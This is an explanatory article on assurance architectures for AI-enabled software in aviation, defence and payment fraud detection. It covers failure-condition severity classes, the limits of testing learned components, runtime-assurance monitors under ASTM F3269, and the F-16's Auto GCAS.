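# Assurance architectures for autonomous and AI-enabled software in aerospace, defence and finance

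## What is an assurance architecture?

An assurance architecture is the arrangement of components, monitors, fallbacks and human roles that gives people confidence that a system will behave acceptably. Aircraft makers have built such arrangements for decades, largely from duplicated hardware, separated power supplies and software that engineers wrote from requirements. The task has become harder because aircraft, weapons and payment systems now contain learned components, which are parts of the software whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* attributes the difficulty to the assumption in conventional methods that a designer can explain every aspect of a design, because nobody can explain a neural network's thousands of numerical weights in that way.

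### Assurance, performance, reliability and trust

Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use, together with the evidence for it. Gathering that evidence continues after the system enters service. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which addresses US defence programmes, divides the work into preparing for assurance, establishing it, and maintaining it while the system operates.

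Performance is narrower and concerns only how well the system does its task. Eight teams entered AI agents in the US military's AlphaDogfight contest, and the winning agent then beat an experienced fighter pilot 5–0 in simulated close combat. Javorsek (2022), in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, attributes the win to better aiming and decision-making. The score is good evidence of skill under the contest's conditions, but it doesn't show what the same software would do with a faulty airspeed reading, or low over hills unlike any in its training. Test scores have the same limit. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that developers often rely only on a neural network's results on held-out data (examples kept back from training) to assure it, and argues that this cannot be enough.

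Reliability is how consistently a system does what its makers intended, and engineers usually express it as a failure rate. Reliable software can still be dangerous, because it may carry out a mistaken requirement perfectly every time. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on showing that aircraft systems are safe, therefore distinguishes failures from errors. A failure is an occurrence after which a part no longer works as intended, while an error is a mistake by people, for example in a requirement or a design. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, found no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rate of learned components.

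Trust is an attitude of the user, and it can be higher or lower than the evidence justifies. A pilot may rely on software that nobody has examined properly, or switch off software with an excellent record. *A Framework for Trusted Artificial Intelligence in High-Consequence Environments* (Slingerland and Perry, 2021) calls trust a "suitcase word", the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's term for a word that people use to carry many different ideas. It also describes how operators of the Aegis naval combat system bring their trust closer to the evidence by leaving the system running, comparing its outputs with their own decisions, and learning when to take over. The FAA avoids speaking of trust in AI altogether, because language that makes software sound like a colleague blurs the designer's responsibility for it.

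### Hazards, severity and probability

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as an aircraft descending towards a hillside while its crew believe it is flying level. Civil aviation uses a more exact term, "failure condition", for a condition that affects the aircraft, its occupants or other people and that failures or errors cause or contribute to. The definition accounts for the phase of flight, the weather and outside events. For example, a brief nose-down command may cause some discomfort at high altitude but may kill everyone aboard just after take-off.

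Severity describes how bad the effect is, and the permitted probability falls as severity rises. The circular accompanies the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule for transport-category aeroplanes, and gives five severity classes. The last column shows the development assurance level, which is how rigorously regulators require a component to be developed.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
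|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; distress, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
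| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement | E |

The average probability per flight hour of a failure condition is the number of times engineers expect it to occur over the life of all aeroplanes of a type, divided by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. Suppose a type has 1,000 aeroplanes and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A failure condition with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour would then occur about six times in the life of the fleet. At 10⁻⁹ the expected number is 0.06, or roughly a one in seventeen chance of it ever occurring. This fits the FAA's definition of an "extremely improbable" failure condition as one not anticipated to occur in the total operational life of all aeroplanes of the type.

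The FAA regards a design that meets its numerical guidelines as having some of the necessary evidence, but perhaps not all of it. It also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and it asks designers to assume that single failures will happen, whatever their calculated probability. For minor failure conditions, it asks for no calculation.

Development assurance levels exist because probability calculations deal poorly with human mistakes. Engineers can test a simple device exhaustively, but a complex system has too many states, some of which nobody can list in advance. Regulators therefore examine how people built the system: whether the requirements are complete and correct, whether the design meets them, and whether the design contains faults. The worst effect of a component's failure determines its level. Software for seat-back films would be level E, and flight-control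 software whose malfunction could bring down an airliner would be level A. The level describes the rigour of the development work, not a measured failure rate.

These classes suit passenger aircraft but need adjusting for other uses. The FAA describes a safety continuum, with scheduled passenger flights at the strict end and experimental flights and small drones at the other. On a small uncrewed aircraft, level D may be appropriate even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. The civil classes also fit uncrewed combat aircraft poorly, because these have no one aboard but still fly over people and may carry weapons.

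### Operational domain, automation and autonomy

Every piece of evidence holds under certain conditions. A system's operational domain is the set of conditions in which it is approved to work. A runway-recognition function might have a domain of daylight and clear air, in which case good test results would reveal little about how it performs in fog. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) planned method for learned components centres on two such definitions, one for the system's operation and one for the learned part. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that developers have had no further guidance on how to write them.

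Automation means that a machine performs a task by following a procedure its designers specified, as an autopilot does when it holds a set altitude. Autonomy means that a system chooses among courses of action in situations its designers did not individually specify. Combat software that turns, climbs or breaks off in response to an opponent has considerable autonomy. Engineers often grade systems on a scale from 0, no automation, to 5, full automation with no limits on where it works. Javorsek judged in 2022 that air combat was struggling to reach level 3, where the system performs the task under stated conditions.

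Learning and autonomy are separate properties. A learned component may only sharpen an image for a human pilot, while a set of handwritten rules may fly an aircraft unaided. Some learned components stop learning before release, and others continue learning in service. The FAA expects to assure fixed components version by version, and treats those that continue learning as a research problem.

Greater autonomy matters to assurance chiefly because it removes the human who would take over when an automatic function gets into difficulty. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a study for NASA, explains that the usual safety argument relies on this handover. If the human has left the cockpit or has too little time to react, another component must take over instead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and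 Autonomous Systems* (2025) accordingly calls for stronger assurance at higher levels of autonomy.

### How a design choice changes what people must prove

Suppose that software manoeuvres a combat aircraft near the ground, and that hitting the ground counts as catastrophic. In the simplest design, which Fenn and colleagues call single channel, a neural network sends commands straight to the flight controls. The drawback is that the network must meet every safety requirement of the function it performs. Its developers would have to show level A rigour and a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹ per hour for the network itself, across every combination of speed, height, attitude and terrain in the operational domain. Fenn and colleagues think this design is unlikely to be acceptable where safety requirements are moderate or higher.

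Now put a safety monitor between the network and the controls. The monitor calculates from position, speed and a terrain map whether the aircraft still has room to pull up, and hands control to a simple recovery function before that room runs out. This is an instance of runtime assurance, the supervision of a complex function during operation. (A complex function is one that nobody can fully verify in advance, whether or not it has learned its behaviour.) The developers no longer have to prove that every command from the network is sound. They have to prove several other things:

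- The monitor detects an approaching collision early enough, in every condition in the operational domain.
- The recovery function then brings the aircraft clear.
- No behaviour of the network can disable or corrupt the monitor.
- The position and terrain data deserve the confidence that the monitor places in them.

The burden of assurance has moved to simpler components that can be assured with older methods. Fenn and colleagues describe a common allocation for conventional software in which the monitor is assigned level A and the complex function level C. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional development assurance, also up to level C, in selected applications such as runway sign classification. A component with level C evidence cannot perform a level A function alone, but the right architecture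 might let it contribute to one.

The match is weaker than it looks, because the complex function can have the lower level only if the monitor catches all of its dangerous failures, and Fenn and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet establish this for learned functions in general. Terrain avoidance is a favourable case because the monitor has a clear test based on physics. A monitor that had to judge whether the network had identified a vehicle correctly would have no such test, and might need to be as complicated as the network.

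The available evidence also influences the design. Engineers add monitors largely because they cannot get adequate evidence about the learned component on its own. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that a purpose of the approach is to limit reliance on parts, such as machine-learning algorithms, that would otherwise need a high degree of trust. Each added monitor brings new obligations. A monitor that only disconnects a faulty function leaves the system without that function, which may be acceptable for a display but not for the only system flying the aircraft. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) notes that crewed aircraft in particular may need to keep operating through a failure. Shared components are also a problem, because if the network and the monitor read the same faulty altimeter, one fault defeats both. Engineers call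 this a common-cause failure.

### A combat aircraft and a card payment

The combat aircraft can now stand as a complete chain:

```
flight data, sensors, terrain map
  → AI pilot (learned component)
  → safety monitor, with recovery function in reserve
  → flight controls
```

The learned component is usually called the "AI pilot." It is software, and the people who design and maintain it remain accountable for it.

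The second system works for a bank. When a customer pays by card, the shop's request travels through the card network to the bank that issued the card, and a decision engine must answer while the customer waits:

```
amount, merchant, place, recent card activity
  → fraud model (learned component)
  → fixed rules and limits, with simpler rules in reserve
  → approve, decline, or ask for more proof of identity
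```

The fraud model produces a score. The rules may decline a payment over a limit regardless of the score, and the reserve rules take over if the model doesn't return a score in time. The engine can err by letting a fraud through or by refusing a legitimate payment, which is called a false decline.

| | Combat aircraft with an AI pilot | Card-payment decision engine |
|---|---|---|
| Worst harm | Deaths in the air or on the ground; loss of the aircraft | Large fraud losses; many customers unable to pay |
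| Reversibility | None after a crash or a weapon strike | Usually good: refunds and second attempts |
| Time to decide | Fractions of a second for control, longer for tactics | A fraction of a second |
| Decisions per day | Many commands per second, but few aircraft and few flight hours | Millions at a large bank |
| Ground truth (the right answer, known afterwards) | Immediate for height and position; late or absent for tactics and targets | Often weeks late, through customers' disputes; largely missing for declined payments |
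| Adversary | Enemy forces that deceive, jam and manoeuvre | Fraudsters who probe the system and adapt |
| Approving body | The armed service's airworthiness authority | Usually the bank's own model validators, with supervisors examining the bank |

The systems differ most in how much experience they generate. Javorsek counted a single test aircraft and very few flight hours for air-combat autonomy in 2022, compared with thousands of vehicles and hundreds of millions of miles for self-driving cars. A payment engine handles plenty of cases, but the labels arrive late and are biased, because the bank can't observe how a payment it refused would have turned out.

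Defence and finance both face opponents, and the civil aviation scheme helps less with these than its precision suggests. The FAA's safety analysis covers outside events such as lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of such events excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts; separate industry standards cover security. A failure rate makes sense for a bearing that wears out, but much less for a weakness that an enemy or a fraudster can find once and then exploit at will. For defence, *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* concludes that adversaries, and conditions unlike those of the field tests, can undermine an argument built on testing alone.

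Approval also differs in each case. An airworthiness authority judges whether an aircraft is fit for safe flight in its approved use. Civil regulators do this for airliners, while armed forces generally clear their own combat aircraft. EASA has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness for civil aviation. A fraud model usually receives no comparable certificate. Instead, competent people inside the bank challenge its design, data, results and limits, which finance calls model validation, and the bank answers to its supervisors for the outcome.

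### Why fraud detection is critical but rarely safety-critical

The FAA described a safety-critical function as one whose failure, when the aircraft needed it, would result in a catastrophic condition. A mistaken decision about a card payment almost never has consequences that severe. The aviation classes measure injury, loss of safety margin and the crew's ability to cope, but not financial loss, so a wrongly refused payment would rank as having no safety effect.

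Most of the harm a fraud engine does to a bank and its customers comes from the accumulation of individually minor errors. A bank that handles ten million legitimate payments a day and wrongly declines one in a thousand turns away 10,000 customers daily, some of whom will stop using the card. Applying aviation's 10⁻⁹ as a rate per decision would allow one false decline every hundred days. The bank could approach that rate by approving nearly every payment, but it would then let through more fraud.

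A refused card may, however, leave someone without medicine or a way home at night, and a failure of the whole engine could stop purchases for a large share of a bank's customers at once. These cases justify fallbacks and close attention to outages, even though not every score puts a life at risk.

The two systems also differ because only the aircraft's safeguard has a default action that is usually safe. Near the ground, it can level the wings and climb, even if this spoils the attack. A payment engine that approves by default lets fraud through, while one that declines by default refuses honest customers, so the bank has to decide how much of one error it will accept to avoid the other.

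## Why is testing not enough for machine-learned software?

Nobody has flown an airliner's control software long enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Regulators accept such software chiefly on evidence of how engineers specified, wrote and checked it, and tests are only part of that evidence. Much of the other evidence is unavailable for a learned component, so tests must support more of the claim that it is reliable enough, although they provide the weakest evidence when the required failure rate is very low.

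### From requirement to tested code

The main standard for civil airborne software is DO-178C. Military airworthiness authorities sometimes use other standards but pursue many of the same objectives, according to Sarathy, Baruah and colleagues, in *Realizing the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. DO-178C asks developers to link each step of their work to the one before. For a warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the chain might look like this:

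1. System requirement: warn the crew when the aircraft, at its present rate of descent, is less than ten seconds from the ground.
2. Software requirement: switch the warning on when height is less than ten times the descent rate.
3. Code: `warn = height < 10 * descent_rate`
4. Tests based on the requirements: descents just inside and just outside the limit, level flight, a missing height reading.
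5. Structural coverage: a measurement of which parts of the code those tests executed.

The tests are written from the requirements, so if they never execute a line of code, either a test is missing or the line does something that is not in the requirements. At level C the tests must execute every statement. Level B adds every outcome of every decision, and level A adds proof that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. An auditor can also pick any line and ask which requirement it implements.

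None of this produces a failure rate. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

### Where the chain breaks

Suppose that a team trains a very small neural network to give the same warning. Let v be the descent rate in tens of metres per second and h the height in hundreds of metres, so that the aircraft is less than ten seconds from the ground whenever v is greater than h. Training might produce this:

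```
a     = max(0, 1.1v − 0.9h − 0.1)
b     = max(0, 0.7v + 0.2h − 2.0)
score = a − 0.7b          (warn if the score is above 0)
```

| Descent rate | Height | Time to ground | a | b | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 100 m | 5 s | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | Warning, correct |
| 10 m/s | 300 m | 30 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | Silence, correct |
| 40 m/s | 100 m | 2.5 s | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.7 | Warning, correct |
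| 60 m/s | 500 m | 8.3 s | 2.0 | 3.2 | −0.24 | Silence, wrong |

The first three tests pass. Together they execute every line, produce both possible outputs, and take each of the two units (a and b) through both zero and a positive value. The testing is complete by any ordinary measure of coverage, yet the network gives no warning in a steep dive eight seconds from the ground. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that even a single test case can achieve full coverage, because every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree.

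Traceability fails as well. The 10 in the handwritten code comes from the ten seconds in the requirement, but the 0.2 in the second line doesn't come from any requirement. A reviewer can't tell whether it is right by reading it, and practical networks have thousands or millions of such numbers.

An engineer can learn a lot about the handwritten rule from tests at nine and eleven seconds, because the code contains one comparison and treats all descents alike. The network offers no such reason to generalise from one descent to another. Sarathy and colleagues worry that software which learns may not give repeatable test results, while Bezzecchi and colleagues reply that a trained network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. The reply is correct for a network that its developers freeze before release, so the network above will miss that dive every time. The difficulty is predicting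 from one test result how the network will handle the next input.

Mathematical proof can sometimes cover what testing cannot. Researchers have proved safety properties of a small collision-avoidance network for whole ranges of inputs, but Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, consider such methods impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. A proof also needs a property that someone can write down exactly, such as "less than ten seconds from the ground", which rules out properties like "this image shows a runway".

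### The statement of concerns

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write industry standards for aerospace, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first document, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), is a "statement of concerns" that compares the existing standards for software, hardware and systems with the way people develop machine learning. The committee later summarised the gap in a briefing, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), as the loss of three assumptions:

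- Engineers work from knowledge that they have expressed as requirements and models. Machine learning works from data.
- People design software for other people to read and audit. Nobody can directly understand the design of a complex learned model.
- Source code traces to functional requirements. The detailed design that training produces does not.

Bezzecchi and colleagues list further concerns from the statement. Developers have difficulty detecting unintended behaviour in unusual cases and showing acceptable performance outside the training data. They also train a network on powerful computers and then run it on a less powerful one aboard the aircraft, where small numerical differences may change its output. The statement concluded that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own.

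The first gap is probably the most fundamental, because training data partly replace the requirement. If the training examples contain no steep dives, a network can fit all of them and still be dangerous in one. The team will notice this only if it has a requirement that doesn't depend on the data.

### How much a clean test record proves

Without the chain, a developer might hope to test the component so heavily that its inner workings no longer matter. Statistics sets a limit to this. Suppose a component fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring:

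```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n                    (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

300 trials without a failure support the claim that the component fails in at most about 1% of cases. The component may be far better, but 300 trials can't show it. For software that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of trials.

| Failure rate to be shown, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one aircraft flying without pause |
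|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000 hours) | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion hours) | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

The fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes in the earlier example would accumulate 60 million hours over its life. If the component never failed, the record would support a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, fifty times the target for catastrophic failure conditions. A single failure would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, increasing the rate further. Retraining the network creates a new component, so strictly speaking the team must start counting again.

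The trials must also be independent. An hour of video at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 images, but consecutive images are nearly identical, and a network that misreads one will probably misread the next. A bank that handles ten million payments a day processes 300,000 in about 45 minutes, but it may wait weeks to learn which decisions were right.

### Two papers from 1993

The problem is older than machine learning. Working at NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) asked in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* whether any statistical method could demonstrate failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which they called ultrareliability. Their example was a system that is allowed to fail in one of a billion ten-hour missions. The expected time to the first failure is more than a million years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing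 10,000.

They then examined two apparent shortcuts. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how a program improves as programmers remove its faults. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

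The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the versions fail independently, two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if two versions actually failed together once in ten million hours, testers could run the system for a century, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

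Butler and Finelli found an exception for very slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Flight controls process ten or more inputs per second, so the exception doesn't apply to them. Butler and Finelli could then either relax the requirement or give up on demonstrating it by experiment, and they liked neither option.

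In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini considered a wider range of evidence, including redundancy and good engineering practice. As they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), each kind of argument reached a limit as requirements became stricter, and even combined, the arguments often fell several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. They never proposed a fixed limit for all software, although others often credit them with one. How much dependability a developer can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

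Defenders of the DO-178 approach argue that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, regulators are right to judge the development process instead. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, because good practice doesn't guarantee an ultra-reliable result and there is little hard evidence of how much each practice helps. They want society to admit its limited confidence, set a less demanding requirement at first, or decline to use the system. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, takes a middle position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

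The best argument for the DO-178 process is its record. Levy and Perl report no commercial crash attributed to a failure of software developed and certified under it. That count depends on how software failure is defined, since in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 the software responded to faulty sensor readings much as its designers had specified. The record is still impressive, but it isn't evidence that learned components are safe, because they don't go through the same process.

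### The replies and what they assume

An assessor can combine earlier evidence about a design with its test record, which needs fewer hours of testing than relying on tests alone. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) shows how much the conclusion then depends on doubt about the earlier evidence. If 90% of newly certified airliner types had an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but the other 10% had a probability of 10⁻², a passenger on a new type would face a risk of about one in a thousand per flight, nearly all of it from the possibility that the certification was wrong.

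Uneventful flights reduce that risk by an amount that depends on how often the bad types crash. After 1,000 uneventful flights, the risk in this example falls to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the bad types crash once in 1,000 flights instead of once in 100, the same record leaves a risk of about 4 × 10⁻⁵, more than 250 times higher. The reply therefore assumes that people know how often approvals are mistaken and how serious the mistakes are. Learned components in safety-critical roles have hardly any history from which to estimate either. Strigini also recommends a second, more modest claim that rests on separate facts. If those facts guaranteed that even a bad type had an accident probability of no more than 10⁻⁴, the passenger's initial risk would drop from 10⁻³ to about 10⁻⁵.

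Simulation can make up the shortage of test hours. Ten thousand computers, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion simulated hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but they say doubts remain about the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each result is correct. If a simulator omits glare from a low sun, no number of simulated hours will show how the software handles it.

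Levy and Perl describe a statistical method that needs fewer samples. It makes many small random changes to an input, records the network's confidence score for its leading wrong answer after each change, fits a normal curve to those scores, and estimates the probability of an error from the curve's tail. On networks of about 300 neurons, the results came within 1% of exact calculations. The method assumes that the samples are suitable and that the normal curve fits, which Levy and Perl acknowledge isn't always the case. It also doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

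Fleet data have the advantage of coming from actual use. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours each would supply the 300,000 hours needed for a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. But their hours can be added together only if all the aircraft run the same software version in comparable conditions and operators record every failure, including those that a pilot corrected before they caused harm. The evidence also arrives only after people have been exposed to the risk.

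The last reply relies on architecture. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes pairing a complex channel with one so simple that it may contain no faults. The calculation then reduces to multiplying the probability that the first channel fails by the probability that the second contains faults. The result holds only if the simple channel can keep the system safe by itself and assessors have good grounds for confidence that it is free of faults.

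Every argument from testing or experience assumes that the trials represent real use. Suppose that 1% of flights take place in fog and none of the tests did. The true failure probability could be as high as about 3/n plus 1%, and increasing n would not remove the 1%. Without other evidence about the missing conditions, a claim of one failure in a billion would require those conditions to make up less than a billionth of use. In combat, an enemy may also seek out the conditions the tests left out.

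### Claim less, or add something provable

Designers can give the learned component a job in which its failures matter less. Collins Aerospace did this with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D and the pilot makes the decision, so nobody has to show a failure rate close to 10⁻⁹. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B. As of August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's draft standard for learned components also went no higher than level C.

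Some functions are too dangerous for that, and Sarathy and colleagues propose to put them under runtime assurance. For the ground warning, the handwritten rule can run beside the network, and the aircraft sounds the alarm if either one triggers it. The network might use camera images to warn of a hillside ahead, and it may still raise false alarms, but it cannot suppress a warning triggered by the rule. As long as the height and descent readings are correct, an engineer can prove from one line of code that the crew will be warned whenever the aircraft is descending and less than ten seconds from the ground, including in the 60 m/s dive that the network missed.

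## How can a simple monitor keep a complex function safe?

The handwritten ground-warning rule can only sound an alarm, so the aircraft still depends on someone reacting to it. Runtime assurance takes over the controls instead. This protects the aircraft only if the system takes over early enough and can recover from wherever the AI pilot has left the aircraft.

### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

The idea came from control engineering. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it in *ASTM F3269* to the Simplex architecture, a term that Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. A Simplex system pairs a high-performance controller, which normally runs the machine, with a simpler and better-verified one that takes over when the machine nears a limit. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described this as using "simplicity to control complexity". A 2013 study at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL)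 called the same idea "run time assurance".

The standards body ASTM International turned it into an industry standard, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. According to Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, the standard grew out of research on stopping fighters from flying into the ground, which NASA later extended to small drones. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) describes four trusted components around the complex function:

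```
flight data, terrain map → input manager → safety monitor

│ selects one source
AI pilot (complex function) ───────────────→  switch → flight controls
recovery function ─────────────────────────→
```

The input manager checks incoming data before the other trusted components use them. The safety monitor watches the aircraft, the AI pilot's commands, or both. The switch passes on commands from only one source at a time. A human may serve as the recovery function, or even as the complex function.

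ASTM counts as complex any function that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance. This includes learned components, as well as a car part with a long service record but no aviation paperwork. If the AI pilot performs a level A function, Nagarajan and colleagues require level A assurance for the trusted components that bound it. Developers can still claim credit for any assurance work they have done on the complex function.

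The standard distinguishes two kinds of limit. The predefined bounds are the limits that the aircraft must never cross, and crossing one counts as a failure of the runtime assurance system even if nobody is hurt. The trigger threshold lies inside those bounds and marks the point at which the monitor acts. (Order limits in automated trading also stop an action before it does damage, although nothing there has to pull out of a dive.)

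Every condition in which the complex function may operate must have a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. ASTM calls the region where both exist the system's coverage. Designers who find a gap must add a monitor or a recovery function, or forbid operation there. For example, a recovery that relies on a 5 g pull-up, in which the wings produce lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight, has no coverage in slow dives, however good the monitor is. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a wing that can just produce 5 g at 200 m/s can produce only 1.25 g at 100 m/s.

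A monitor also enforces only the limits that someone thought to specify. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) starts with a hazard analysis of neural-network autopilots flying in formation, uses it to identify safety constraints, and then discusses monitors for collisions and for a geofence (a boundary that the aircraft may not cross). If the analysis had missed a third hazard, such as running out of fuel, a monitor that enforced only those two limits would not protect against it.

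The monitor also depends on its inputs. Nagarajan and colleagues say that unassured data must not corrupt the monitor, and the standard's remedy is to check independent measurements against known models of behaviour. If the altimeter shows a steady height while the inertial sensors indicate a descent of 100 m/s, at least one of them is wrong. The check can't catch a common-cause failure that shifts both readings so that they still agree.

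### How early must the monitor act?

The monitor must act while the recovery function can still keep the aircraft within every limit. Recovery starts only after all the delays, when the aircraft will be in a worse state than when the monitor detected the danger.

Suppose an aircraft is diving at 200 m/s along a path 30 degrees below the horizontal. The recovery function pulls up at 5 g, and half a second passes between the monitor's measurement and the start of the pull-up.

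```
descent rate           = 200 × sin 30°             = 100 m/s
height lost in delay   = 0.5 × 100                 = 50 m
radius of the pull-up  = 200² / ((5 − 1) × 9.81)   ≈ 1,019 m
height lost in pull-up = 1,019 × (1 − cos 30°)     ≈ 137 m
total                                              ≈ 187 m
```

The calculation treats the pull-up as part of a circle flown at constant speed. It assumes that the full 5 g is available immediately and that gravity always cancels 1 g of it. The gravity assumption is slightly pessimistic, because only part of gravity opposes the pull-up when the flight path is sloping. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives equations for a wings-level pull-up that account for the slope, and these reduce the calculated height loss from 137 m to 134 m.

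It is optimistic to assume that the load builds up instantly. With a lag of 0.2 seconds, the aircraft loses nearly 20 m more height. The monitor must also allow for measurement errors. If the altimeter may read 10 m too high and the terrain map may show the ground 15 m too low, the monitor must act at an indicated height of at least 212 m, or about 230 m with the lag.

The required height changes quickly with speed and angle:

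| Speed | Dive angle | Descent rate | Height needed, before errors | Time to the ground at that height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s | 15° | 52 m/s | 61 m | 1.2 s |
| 200 m/s | 30° | 100 m/s | 187 m | 1.9 s |
| 200 m/s | 60° | 173 m/s | 596 m | 3.4 s |
| 300 m/s | 30° | 150 m/s | 382 m | 2.5 s |

No fixed height or fixed time suits all four dives. If the rule that warns at ten seconds controlled the aircraft, it would interrupt the 30-degree dive at 1,000 m, more than 800 m higher than necessary. A fixed height of 187 m would let the aircraft crash in the 60-degree dive. The monitor therefore has to calculate the recovery from the aircraft's current state many times a second. It must also allow for the time a banked or inverted aircraft needs to roll upright before it can pull up. In the 30-degree dive, the aircraft loses 100 m for each second of rolling.

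ASTM's 2017 edition listed four steps that the threshold must allow time for: processing the sensor data, deciding, starting the manoeuvre, and completing it. Designers must work out the times for the last two steps separately for each recovery function. In the 30-degree dive, every tenth of a second saved in the first three steps lets the monitor trigger recovery 10 m later.

### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter has the best operating record of this kind of monitor. It guards against crashes caused by human pilots losing consciousness, becoming disoriented or concentrating too long on a target. According to AFRL, which developed it with the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls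 up.

The collision-avoidance system's designers ranked its aims: first do no harm, then avoid impeding the pilot, and then prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because an unnecessary pull-up could cause an accident in close formation or ruin a low-level attack. Pilots who distrust the system will also switch it off and lose its protection.

The ranking limits how early Auto GCAS may intervene. An intervention is a nuisance if the pilot had the situation under control, so the system waits until the last instant, by which time an alert pilot would have pulled up. In the 30-degree dive, this leaves a narrow window for intervention that ends about 1.9 seconds from the ground. Larger allowances for sensor and terrain errors would make the system intervene earlier, closer to the point where pilots regard it as interference. ASTM's 2017 edition likewise advised manufacturers to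 minimise nuisance triggers because they undermine users' confidence.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes one case in which a pilot from an allied country passed out during a training manoeuvre and the aircraft righted itself. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to those two types.

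These saves are strong evidence that automatic recovery works in real emergencies. They don't give a success rate, because they leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent. AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, but a count of saves can't confirm that figure.

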